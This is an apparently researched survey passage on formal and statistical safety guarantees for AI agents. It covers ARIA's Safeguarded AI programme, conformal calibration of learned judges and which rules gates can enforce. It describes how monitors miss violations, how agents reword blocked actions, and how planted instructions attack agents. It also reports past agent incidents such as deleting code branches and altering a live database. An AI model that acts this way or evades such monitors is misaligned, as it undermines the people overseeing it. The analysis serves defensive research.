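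Dalrymple's plan and the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues together suggest the following procedure for a system in operation:

1. The AI proposes a policy for a limited period, such as the next hour, with a certificate that the policy meets the limit.
2. A proof checker, itself formally verified, checks the certificate against the world model and specification.
3. If the certificate passes, the policy takes control. If it fails, the policy stays out of use, and the AI can revise it using the checker's error messages or counterexamples.
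4. A monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows, and hands control to a fallback controller if they disagree.
5. When the period ends, the AI needs a valid certificate for the next one. Otherwise the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode.

Shorter periods are easier to verify and give the world model less time to go wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* = 0.001, this lower bound is about 99% for ten steps but 37% for a thousand.

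### Why AI might make proofs affordable

Formal proofs about software are expensive because they take a lot of highly specialised work. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of it. A proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people can trust a proof without trusting the AI that found it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training a prover in a loop: one model translates ordinary mathematics into formal statements, another tries to prove them, and each success provides training data for both. The prover would learn only mathematics and computer science, which would limit its ability to do harm.

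They also expect costs to fall with use, because a developer could reuse a good specification and verification method but has to repeat thorough testing for each new system.

The case for AI-written world models is weaker than the case for AI-written proofs. Language models can draft a world model as a program that experts can read, and can look for cases the experts missed. But although a short program can reject a wrong proof, no short program can check whether a model of a power grid matches the real grid. A valid proof can therefore rest on a wrong world model.

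### Provable compliance down to the hardware

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a related proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, engineers would start with simple sensors, memory and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and reveals tampering. They would then combine these parts into larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs of the parts. The proposal starts with hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of their chips.

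Some of the suggested uses are narrow, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Others would replace the neural network altogether. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described software that examined a neural network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the method the network had learned. His team then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the method adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. He called it a toy example, and extracting a readable program from a network that drives a car would be much harder.

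Tegmark also argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human experts at any task, should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, just as drugs are illegal without them. Such a law would in effect ban AGI unless someone could produce the bounds.

### The gap between the model and the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that guarantees of this kind are very unlikely in the near term for the threats that matter most. He objects mainly that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that bugs in the code would not make the software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes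 about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

His other objections concern what a useful proof would require:

- **Models of complex threats.** Predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would mean simulating a human body of 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.
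- **Data about the starting state.** Google researchers took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.
- **Help from AI.** Dickson expects AI to improve theorem proving, but to transform modelling only once it is far more capable than human experts, which would be too late.
- **A link between proof and machine.** A buyer can check a proof about a DNA synthesiser without knowing whether the synthesiser on the bench is the one that the proof describes.

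In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that the proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomed formally verified software but did not think it could replace work on making AI itself safe.

Supporters reply first that a model can be useful without being exact. It only has to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything that could happen, even if it also includes things that could not. For example, the car's designers can assume wet-road braking of 4 metres per second squared at all times. They then don't have to measure the road exactly, but the car will drive more cautiously.

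The same approach to DNA would avoid simulating a body. Supporters suggest refusing to make any virus with a protein that could help it enter a human cell. This rule would block some useful gene therapies, and it still seems incomplete because, as Dickson points out, someone could do harm by inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with a gene-editing tool. A commenter on Dickson's post objects that the original proposal was only for a synthesiser that cannot make certain known pathogens, which does not require predicting the effects of every possible sequence.

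Supporters also limit where they would use guaranteed safe AI. They concede that it is a poor fit for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation, and see better prospects in power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. To handle errors that remain in the world model, they rely on monitoring and a fallback controller. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

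These replies answer the demand for exact models and complete data well. They also correct Dickson's impression that supporters mostly expect failure rates of zero, since Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly accept bounds on probability. Cryptographic signatures and tamper-evident hardware could partly solve the problem of matching a proof to a machine, although someone would still have to trust the hardware.

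The replies do not show how to establish that a model is conservative. The braking value of 4 and the *ε* in the formula for the model's errors both have to come from measurements, so the guarantee still depends on testing. Monitoring helps only if it gives enough warning. If the car reaches ice where its brakes deliver only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the monitor detects the ice with 50 metres left, there is no safe action to switch to.

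Restricting the domain also weakens the original argument for guarantees. Much of that argument rests on the risk that very capable AI could deceive its testers or manipulate people, but proofs look feasible in the domains where human behaviour matters least. A verified grid controller would be valuable, but it would not stop a different AI from persuading an engineer to switch the controller off.

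Dickson's forecast about AI looks too pessimistic for software. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 programme plan, Ammann reports that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. But this is evidence about writing code, and Dickson's doubts were mainly about modelling the physical world. In a reply to Dickson, Omohundro agreed with most of his specific points but drew different conclusions, partly because he expects both attackers and AI's mathematical abilities to become much stronger within a decade.

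### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. His original plan was to build a complete gatekeeper and demonstrate it in at least one narrow domain where full deployment could be worth billions of pounds. Electricity grids were an obvious candidate. ARIA (2024) put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion in 2022/3, so even a small improvement could save a lot of money.

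Dalrymple also hoped that a working gatekeeper would persuade the leading developers and governments to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his simplified model, such an agreement could hold if the work took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI during that time.

The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for a team that would have adapted AI models to work with the gatekeeper. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that recent AI models had all exceeded his expectations, and that many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would probably arrive anyway. He moved the programme's effort to the tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

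ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original demonstration was meant to show a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. This assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

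ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann expects the tools to be used on physical systems later, but the programme ends in late 2027.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to model physical systems, so they do not confirm Dickson's critique. But the programme has moved towards the work he thought formal verification could do, and away from the demonstration that would have tested his main claim. The choice of cybersecurity has a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier US military research programme that Ammann points to. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

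### Results for power grids and other physical systems

ARIA's account of the programme does not report a gatekeeper controlling a real power grid, or any measured improvement on one. One of its projects, described in the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, set out to use several learning agents to coordinate devices at the edge of the grid. The Oxford team says that a lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting such agents, which makes the grid a sensible place to try a gatekeeper.

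In the supply-chain project, SAILS, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. ARIA gives no figures for safety or cost.

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) train neural networks to serve as barrier certificates for systems whose equations are unknown, using only queries to a simulator. A general method would have to sample the whole range of states, which for 1,000 variables with ten values each would mean 10¹⁰⁰⁰ points.

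Their method avoids this for monotone systems, in which raising any variable or input never lowers any variable later. The water tank is an example, because more water or a wider valve now never means less water later. A single query at 10 cubic metres with the valve fully open therefore covers every lower volume and every smaller valve setting. With many variables, the method divides the states into cells and checks only selected points on their boundaries. Under mild assumptions about the cells, the number of queries grows only linearly with the number of variables.

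Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic network with 1,000 variables and a coupled-oscillator network with 13,659, and also tested power-system models. Competing methods either failed to find a certificate or ran out of memory. These results are good evidence that proofs can scale to large monotone systems. Many real systems aren't monotone, because raising one quantity often lowers another. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be rewritten as a larger monotone one, but a grid operator would still have to show that the simulator's behaviour includes everything the real grid might do.

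## Using learned judges with statistical error bounds

A barrier certificate works for a water tank because a sensor can measure the volume of water, but no sensor can tell whether a sentence about Anna being back in hospital discloses personal data. Supporters of learned judges argue that applying many of the most important rules requires interpreting language in this way, so a model has to do it, and any guarantee can only be statistical. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) accept this for language-model agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, where "guarantee" means a bound on a probability.

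### Rules that depend on meaning

A fixed rule can recognise some dangerous commands from their text, such as one that wipes a disk. Others look exactly like harmless ones. For example, a thief and a programmer fixing a fault may use the same command to read a stored password.

In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) tested a new set of rules for cloud software. The rules raised overall accuracy on unseen actions from 48% to 56%, but accuracy did not change on three categories that depend mainly on intent, such as copying data out of a database. On a collection of mostly such cases, rules scored 48%, while four language-model judges scored 84% to 85%.

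Yang worked alone and used collected examples instead of live traffic. The rules also matched patterns in the actions themselves. A gate like FORGE, which tracks where data came from, could tell some of the same cases apart. It would not help in Anna's case if the user typed the sentence about her, because nothing would label that text as medical.

Companies already use learned judges in this role. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks each tool call. Anthropic lists past incidents in which an agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, or tried to alter a live database. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

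### The trade between misses and false blocks

A typical judge gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Auto mode's stages show a similar trade-off. According to gu-log (2026), which relays Anthropic's figures, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real calls and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% but missed 17%. With only 52 examples, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

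Suppose the payments assistant's judge gives three scores, with these frequencies:

| Score | Messages with personal data | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% |
| Medium | 25% | 15% |
| Low | 5% | 80% |

If the gate blocks only high-scoring messages, it misses 30% of violations and blocks 5% of harmless messages. If it also blocks medium-scoring messages, it misses only 5% of violations but blocks 20% of harmless messages. To miss only 1% of violations, it would also have to block four-fifths of the low-scoring messages at random, and it would then block 84% of harmless messages.

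In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which rule gives the fewest false blocks for any permitted miss rate. The rule ranks the scores by how much more common each is among violations than among acceptable messages. Here the ratios are 14 for high, 1.7 for medium and 0.06 for low. The rule blocks messages with the highest-ranked scores first and continues until it meets the miss limit, choosing at random which messages to block in the last group if necessary. Each permitted miss rate therefore has a lowest achievable false-block rate, and these pairs form a frontier. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this result to gates and concludes that no rule, ensemble or wrapper using the same information can achieve better error rates than those on the frontier.

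A developer who wants fewer errors of both kinds therefore needs a judge that makes better use of each message, or needs to give the judge more information. Adding a second judge may help. If two judges each miss 10% of violations, a gate that blocks a message when either judge flags it misses between 0% and 10%, depending on how much their errors overlap. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, the gate wrongly blocks between 5% and 10% of them.

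Extra context helps only if the judge can use it. Ray built 123 pairs of cases in which the tool call and the instruction were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance at picking out the unauthorised case. Given the context, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked 97% of the pairs correctly (counting ties as half), compared with 56% for a model with 3 billion and 50% for one with half a billion.

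### How misses accumulate

Even a 1% miss rate can be too high for an assistant that takes many steps. If *H* steps each propose a violation, and the judge misses each one independently with probability *β*, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − *β*)ᴴ.

With *β* = 0.01 and 50 steps, this is about 39%. Most assistants propose violations far less often than at every step. If each step has a 2% chance of being a violation, the figure falls to about 1%.

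Independence is a strong assumption, because a judge that misses one message about Anna will probably miss a similar one. Without independence, the chance of at least one miss in 50 violating steps could be as low as 1% or as high as 50%, the sum of the individual chances. Ray uses this sum to set a safe limit for each step. To keep the risk for a whole session at or below *δ*, the miss rate at each step must be at most *δ*/*H*. A 10% limit over 50 steps requires a miss rate of at most 0.2% per step.

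Adding up failure probabilities also gives a bound for systems with several layers of checks. Bensalem and colleagues propose separate layers for the user's instructions and policies, the state of the environment, and the machine's physical movements. If each layer's guarantee holds with probability 99%, all three hold together with probability at least 97%. They say that estimating such probabilities from agent logs is an open problem, because each step in a log depends on earlier ones.

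### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a target *τ*. For the personal-data rule, it works as follows:

1. People label *n* messages that break the rule.
2. The judge scores each of them.
3. Software sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
4. It calculates (*n* + 1)*τ* and rounds down to a whole number *k*.
5. It sets the threshold at the *k*th lowest score, and the gate blocks every message that scores at least that much.

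With 99 labelled violations and a 5% target, *k* is 5. If a new violation comes from the same source as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest five places, a 5% chance. The gate meets the target however bad the judge is, but with a bad judge it blocks many more harmless messages.

The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the labelled and live violations is equally likely. The assumption would fail if a company calibrated its judge on messages in English and users then began writing in Polish. Such bounds also fail when someone adapts inputs to the judge.

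The miss rate of Claude Code's auto mode depends heavily on the violations tested. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of a study in which auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions, compared with 17% in Anthropic's own set. The two figures are compatible because they describe different populations; the study deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

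Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calibrated filters on one dataset and applied them to another, for tasks such as question answering. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold as it receives feedback did no better on these sudden changes in the data, but it cut violations of the target from 60% to 4% when the changes were gradual. For the payments assistant, such feedback would require someone to find and label the disclosures that got through.

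Some online methods avoid assumptions about the data by controlling only the long-run average. One of them, conformal decision theory, underlies the algorithm in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). The long-run average can be low even if many disclosures occur in the first week. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi (2026) argues that a regulated organisation cannot wait for the average to settle, and proposes a certificate meant to hold at every round.

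The basic conformal guarantee is an average over possible sets of labelled examples, so an unlucky set can produce a gate whose miss rate exceeds the target. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use a stronger guarantee that bounds the chosen gate's miss rate below the target with 90% confidence. They choose among prompts instead of thresholds because many commercial models do not provide a usable score. Their simpler method generates 20 prompts, tests each on held-out examples, and keeps the certified prompt that lets through the largest number of harmless messages.

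In a test of sensitive-information disclosure, the target was to miss no more than 30% of violations. This method's prompt missed 15% and passed 97% of harmless responses, while an unoptimised prompt missed 52% and passed all the harmless responses. The improvement is large, but 30% is a very loose target for medical details.

### Why calibration can end in refusing everything

If (*n* + 1)*τ* is less than 1, *k* is zero, so there is no score to use as the threshold and the only setting with a guarantee is to block everything. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 labelled violations, and the 0.2% target for a 50-step session needs at least 499. With fewer, the guarantee requires blocking everything even if the judge is perfect, because there are too few examples to distinguish it from a slightly worse one.

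Calibrating on whole sessions avoids dividing the limit by the number of steps. For a 10% limit per session, nine recorded sessions would be enough in principle. But each future session as a whole would have to resemble the recorded ones, including in its length and the order of events.

The method of Jawad and colleagues has a similar minimum. To certify one prompt at a 10% target with 90% confidence, the judge must catch at least 22 labelled violations without a miss. Testing 20 prompts raises this to 51, because one of them is more likely to do well by luck. In 4 of 12 tests on prompt injection, the method certified none of its 20 prompts. A second method, which used the test results to write better prompts, succeeded in all 12. At the 10% target, one of its judges passed only 58% of harmless inputs, compared with 86% at a 30% target.

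A gate may also have to refuse a lot because the model behind it errs too often. Let *μ* be the share of proposed messages that break the rule and *α* the largest acceptable share among those sent. Kotte shows that any method must refuse at least

(*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

of all messages. If 20% of proposals disclose personal data and at most 5% of sent messages may do so, the gate must refuse at least 15.8%. Only a judge that never refuses a harmless message could achieve this minimum. Better calibration cannot lower it, but a model that proposes fewer violations can.

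### What an average can hide

The payments rule limits harm to particular people, but a statistical guarantee may cover a much broader average. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment order, where a wrong account number matters far more than an odd phrase in the message. In the paper's data, fields that set an action's destination made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on violations across all fields could allow violations in about 8% of destination fields. In one test with a 10% limit, the gate let through violations in only 2.9% of all fields, but it let through every destination field that an attacker had changed.

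To fix this, they set a separate threshold for each type of field. This protects destinations, for which they had between 145 and 531 examples per model. Credentials such as passwords were too rare for this to work, with at most 22 examples. The lowest limit they could certify for credentials averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model, so they pooled these fields with other high-risk ones.

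The denominator of the error rate also matters. If one message in a hundred contains personal data, a gate that allows everything satisfies the rule "at most 1% of messages are disclosures that get through". Ray's calibration avoids this by measuring the miss rate only among violations.

### Results for 23 judges

*What Can Be Enforced?*, a July 2026 preprint by Ray, tests what it takes to get these guarantees. Ray had 23 judges score 132 instructions from AgentDojo (97 users' tasks and 35 attackers' goals), then repeatedly split the instructions in half, calibrating on one half and measuring errors on the other.

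With a 5% miss target, calibration made every judge block everything because each half held only 17 or 18 violations. With a 10% target, the threshold was the lowest score among those violations, so a single innocent-looking attack could lower it. At this target, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, missed 1.0% of violations and falsely blocked 78% of users' tasks. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the uncertainty was too large to confirm that it met the target.

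These results probably overstate how often a judge would block acceptable actions in a real assistant. The judges saw instructions without the surrounding conversation, and some attackers' goals look harmless unless the judge knows who asked. On a separate set of 60 written-out tool calls, with the same 10% target, a 7-billion-parameter judge missed 6.4% of violations and falsely blocked 3% of acceptable calls, while a 3-billion-parameter judge falsely blocked 58%. That set was small and put together for the study, so it may be too easy.

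Ray also ran live agents with a gate, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 949 runs with planted instructions in each setting. Ray fixed the thresholds in advance without calibrating them, so these gates had no statistical guarantee.

| Judge | All calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
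| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge's gate clearly reduced successful attacks, but much of the reduction may have come from blocking so many calls. A gate that blocked 78% of calls at random would stop about 35 of 45 attacks if each needed a single call and the agent never retried. The gate's interference with the agent's work was clearest in office tasks, where no attack succeeded with or without the gate. The gate still blocked 85% of calls there, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's gate interfered little, but its overall effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

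### How a refusal changes later proposals

An agent usually responds to a refusal by trying something else, so a gate changes the actions it later has to judge. Ray compared 389 runs with and without the smaller judge's gate, matched by task and attack. In 34 pairs the attack succeeded only without the gate, and in 5 it succeeded only with the gate. For the larger judge the figures were 29 and 22, so its gate led to almost as many successful attacks as it prevented.

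Scores from ungated runs cannot predict how many times a gate will have to refuse a system. Suppose two payments assistants both propose telling the landlord that Anna is in hospital. After a refusal, one writes "rent will be late" and the other rewords the disclosure. Their logs from ungated runs could be identical, because nothing in those runs was refused. A gate would have to refuse the first assistant once and the second at least twice. Ray proves that no analysis of ungated logs and judge scores alone can always tell such systems apart.

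This kind of feedback can also undermine conformal calibration. If developers label violations from ungated runs, their examples won't include the second attempts an agent makes after being blocked, which may be harder to recognise. Developers can collect examples with the gate on, but changing the threshold may then change the agent's behaviour again.

A gate can do better if it takes earlier refusals into account. Ray worked out the best gates for a simple model in which the agent gets one retry. A retry after a high-scoring proposal was a violation 60% of the time, and a retry after a low-scoring one 2% of the time, although the judge gave both retries the same score. With the risk of letting a violation through limited to 5%, a gate that used the first score blocked an average of 0.55 acceptable proposals per session, compared with 1.14 for the best gate with a single fixed threshold.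 Ray chose the model's probabilities by hand, so a developer would have to measure how a real agent responds to refusals before designing such a gate.

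## Which rules can be enforced, and which rule sets can be analysed

A gate could not enforce every rule, even with a judge that never made a mistake. It has to decide before each action, using only the past and the proposed action, but some rules depend on what happens later or on how the system would behave in other circumstances. Separately, rule authors would like to use software to work out in advance what a set of rules allows, but this becomes harder, and eventually impossible, as the rule language becomes more expressive.

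### Monitors that can only stop a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program just before a violation. Firewalls and most protections in operating systems work this way. His argument relies on three facts about such a monitor:

- It sees only one run of the program, so the rule has to classify each run as acceptable or unacceptable without reference to other runs.
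- It cannot see the future, so it must stop a run that breaks the rule now, even if a later step would put things right.
- It has to reject an unacceptable run after finitely many steps.

Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to remember whether the program has read one. In another, a seller whose customer has paid may do nothing except deliver. A monitor can enforce this too, but the seller can still keep the money by doing nothing. The customer wants a rule that payment guarantees delivery. That is not a safety property, because the seller could still deliver later, however long the customer has waited.

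A gate also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as "every payment is confirmed within an hour", because it can neither stop the clock nor make the bank reply. Schneider makes the same point about a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a shared resource. If the limit is measured in program steps instead, a monitor can enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps. Basin (2012) refined Schneider's theory, and Ray credits this line of work with separating the actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe.

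Safety properties are easy to combine. If one monitor enforces the payments cap and another enforces revocation, running both enforces both rules. If a rule is hard to check, a monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that implies it. The stricter rule may block some acceptable behaviour, or in the extreme case all of it.

### Monitors that can hold actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied edit automata, which can suppress a program's action, release it later, or insert an action of their own. They required a monitor to be sound (what it lets out always obeys the rule) and transparent (it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule). Without the transparency requirement, a monitor that lets nothing out would count as enforcing almost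 any rule.

Suppose the assistant only writes entries in a company's own ledger, and every payment entry must eventually be followed by a confirmation entry. An edit automaton can enforce this as follows:

1. It intercepts the payment entry, stores it, and tells the assistant that the entry succeeded.
2. It stores every later entry until a confirmation arrives.
3. It then writes all the stored entries to the ledger in their original order.

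A payment appears in the ledger only after its confirmation arrives. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. A rule is a renewal property if an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are acceptable. A run that alternates payments and confirmations becomes acceptable again after every confirmation, and the monitor can then release what it has stored. If the run has endless payments and no confirmations, only the empty beginning is acceptable, so the monitor releases nothing. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

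The monitor cannot enforce some other liveness properties, such as Ligatti and colleagues' example that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program could open two resources, then close and reopen each in turn forever. This obeys the rule, but at least one resource is always open from then on, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release all the actions so far. Overlapping payments have the same problem if each needs its own confirmation and the monitor has to keep the entries in order.

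### Why irreversible payments remove this power

Holding an action back works only if the monitor can convincingly simulate the action. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor cannot simulate sending an e-mail, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send the e-mail. Similarly, if the monitor holds back a bank transfer, the bank has nothing to confirm.

Ray uses this to prove that no gate can enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed" for irreversible payments. When the assistant proposes its first payment, the confirmation may or may not follow. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the assistant has broken the rule and the gate cannot take the money back. If the gate blocks the payment and the confirmation would have come, the gate has interfered with an acceptable run. Replacing the payment doesn't help, because an equivalent payment raises the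 same problem and a different action changes an acceptable run.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), an earlier report, gives a more general version of this limit. It applies to monitors that must release each action of an acceptable run before examining the next. If the program can attempt any sequence of actions, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can suppress and insert actions. The report recommends this strict requirement for interactive programs, which need the result of one action before choosing another. Most language-model agents work this way, because they read a tool's output before deciding what to do next.

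A monitor can enforce more if it has information about what the program will do. For example, if a developer has modified every program to close its resources before it exits, even a monitor that can only stop programs can let one open a resource, because the program will close it. Similarly, CaMeLoT can check some liveness properties because it has access to an agent's whole plan in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues write its rules in computation tree logic, which has symbols for "on every path" and "eventually".

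A designer who cannot enforce the rule itself can often enforce a useful substitute. For example, a gate could refuse any new payment until the bank has confirmed the last one. This substitute is a safety property, and it leaves at most one payment unconfirmed. However, a single lost confirmation would stop all payments until someone dealt with it.

### Secrecy and other rules about many runs

A monitor cannot enforce some rules because they concern what the system does across many runs. Secrecy is the most important example. Suppose Anna is either in hospital or at home, and the assistant tells her landlord either that the rent will arrive on Friday or that it will arrive on Monday. If all four combinations of place and day can happen, the landlord cannot be sure from the message where Anna is. If the assistant writes "Friday" only when she is in hospital and "Monday" only when she is at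 home, anyone who knows how the assistant works can tell from the message where she is.

Neither message looks suspicious, and both runs of the leaky assistant are also possible runs of the harmless one. A monitor that observes a single run therefore cannot distinguish the two assistants. Schneider uses this kind of argument to show that rules about information flow are not safety properties. In 2008, Michael Clarkson and Schneider named rules about sets of runs "hyperproperties".

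A gate can create a leak by blocking actions. If it removed the "Friday, at home" and "Monday, in hospital" runs from the harmless assistant, the day in each remaining run would reveal where Anna is. By contrast, removing runs never violates a safety property.

Ligatti and colleagues mention another rule of the same type as secrecy, which requires a program's cryptographic keys to be spread evenly over all possible keys. No single key can satisfy or violate this rule. A limit on a judge's miss rate is similar, because one miss doesn't show that the rate is too high.

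In practice, designers enforce a stricter safety property that implies secrecy. Information-flow control, for instance, can forbid any message to the landlord that may depend on medical data. A gate can check this in a single run by following labels on the data, provided that the labels record every influence, including when medical data only determines which of two harmless-looking messages is sent. The gate will also block messages that depend on medical data without revealing it. Designers can instead run the assistant twice on the same request, once with the medical record and once with a blank, and compare the messages. This works poorly for a language model that picks its words at random, because the two runs may differ for reasons unrelated to Anna's record.

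### What an agent's gate can enforce

Ray gives an exact answer for gates on irreversible actions. Suppose a gate is deterministic and can look up a fixed list of facts. It can enforce a rule, provided that at least one run satisfies the rule, exactly when both of the following hold:

- The rule is a safety property.
- The gate's memory can recognise which histories are still acceptable.

Here, a gate enforces a rule if it never lets a violation through and never alters an acceptable run. The gate's memory consists of a finite set of states, a few registers that store values such as an account number, and counters. It can keep a separate counter for each recipient, so it can enforce the payments cap even with an unlimited number of recipients.

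If both conditions hold, the gate is easy to build. It tracks the history and refuses any action that would make the history unacceptable.

A proof by contradiction shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, some infinite run breaks it even though every beginning of that run is also the beginning of an acceptable run. The gate has to allow each action in that run because the actions so far could still lead to an acceptable one, so it allows the whole unacceptable run. A gate that chooses at random cannot enforce such a rule either.

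The payments assistant's personal-data rule meets the first condition, but enforcing it also requires knowing whether a message contains personal data. The theorem assumes that the gate has this information. If a learned judge supplies it, the judge's mistakes lead to enforcement errors even when the gate itself works perfectly.

Ray's result modestly extends the classical theory, as the paper makes fairly clear. It is useful because it covers actions that carry unlimited data and cannot be undone. However, it assumes that refusing an action has no effect on the outside world. This is reasonable for most payments, but not when the agent has already cancelled a traveller's old flight and is then refused the new booking.

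### Finding out what a rule set allows

A company with hundreds of rules would like software to find mistakes in them before deployment. One of the simplest checks is whether any sequence of actions could break a given rule. A rule that nothing can break is probably a mistake. For instance, an author might cap total payments at £500 but forget to add each payment to the total.

Ray proves that this question is undecidable for some rule languages, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every rule set. Two counters are enough to make it undecidable if rules can raise them, lower them and test whether they are zero. Marvin Minsky showed that a machine with two such counters can carry out any computation. Ray turns each instruction of such a machine into a rule and treats halting as the violation. The violation can then happen exactly when the machine halts, and no program can decide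 whether every such machine halts.

A gate can still enforce these rules, because for each action it only has to update the counters and check the new values. Some policies with falling counters may also be simple enough to analyse, such as one in which a refund lowers a recipient's total. But an author who uses a language that allows falling counters has no guarantee that the analysis will finish.

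Ray also describes a restricted language in which software can always answer the question. Its counters can only go up, and rules can compare them only with fixed numbers. A rule about one recipient can use only that recipient's counters. The analysis takes polynomial space, meaning that the memory it needs grows no faster than some power of the length of the rule set, although the time may grow exponentially. Two simplifications make the analysis possible:

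- With a cap of £500, all totals above £500 are equivalent, because a total never comes down again. In whole pounds, the software has to consider only 502 cases, from £0 to "£501 or more".
- Recipients' totals do not affect one another. If any sequence of payments takes some recipient over the cap, the payments to that recipient are enough to do so, and the software can ignore everyone else.

The language can express the payments cap, revocation, limits on how often an agent acts, and a rule that users must log in before they access data. It forbids resetting a counter at midnight, so Ray implements a daily cap by starting a new counter for each combination of recipient and day. A trusted clock has to supply the date, because otherwise the agent could get a new allowance by giving a false date.

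Small additions can again make the rule language too powerful to analyse. For example, if rules could compare two counters, a rule author could count additions in one and subtractions in the other, and treat the difference as the real value. Neither counter would ever go down, but the difference could, and rules could test whether it was zero by checking whether the counters were equal. This would bring back the counters that make analysis undecidable.

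Ray tested the two simplifications with a program that tries every case for caps up to three and sequences of up to five actions. The test could catch a careless error, but it is not a machine-checked proof.

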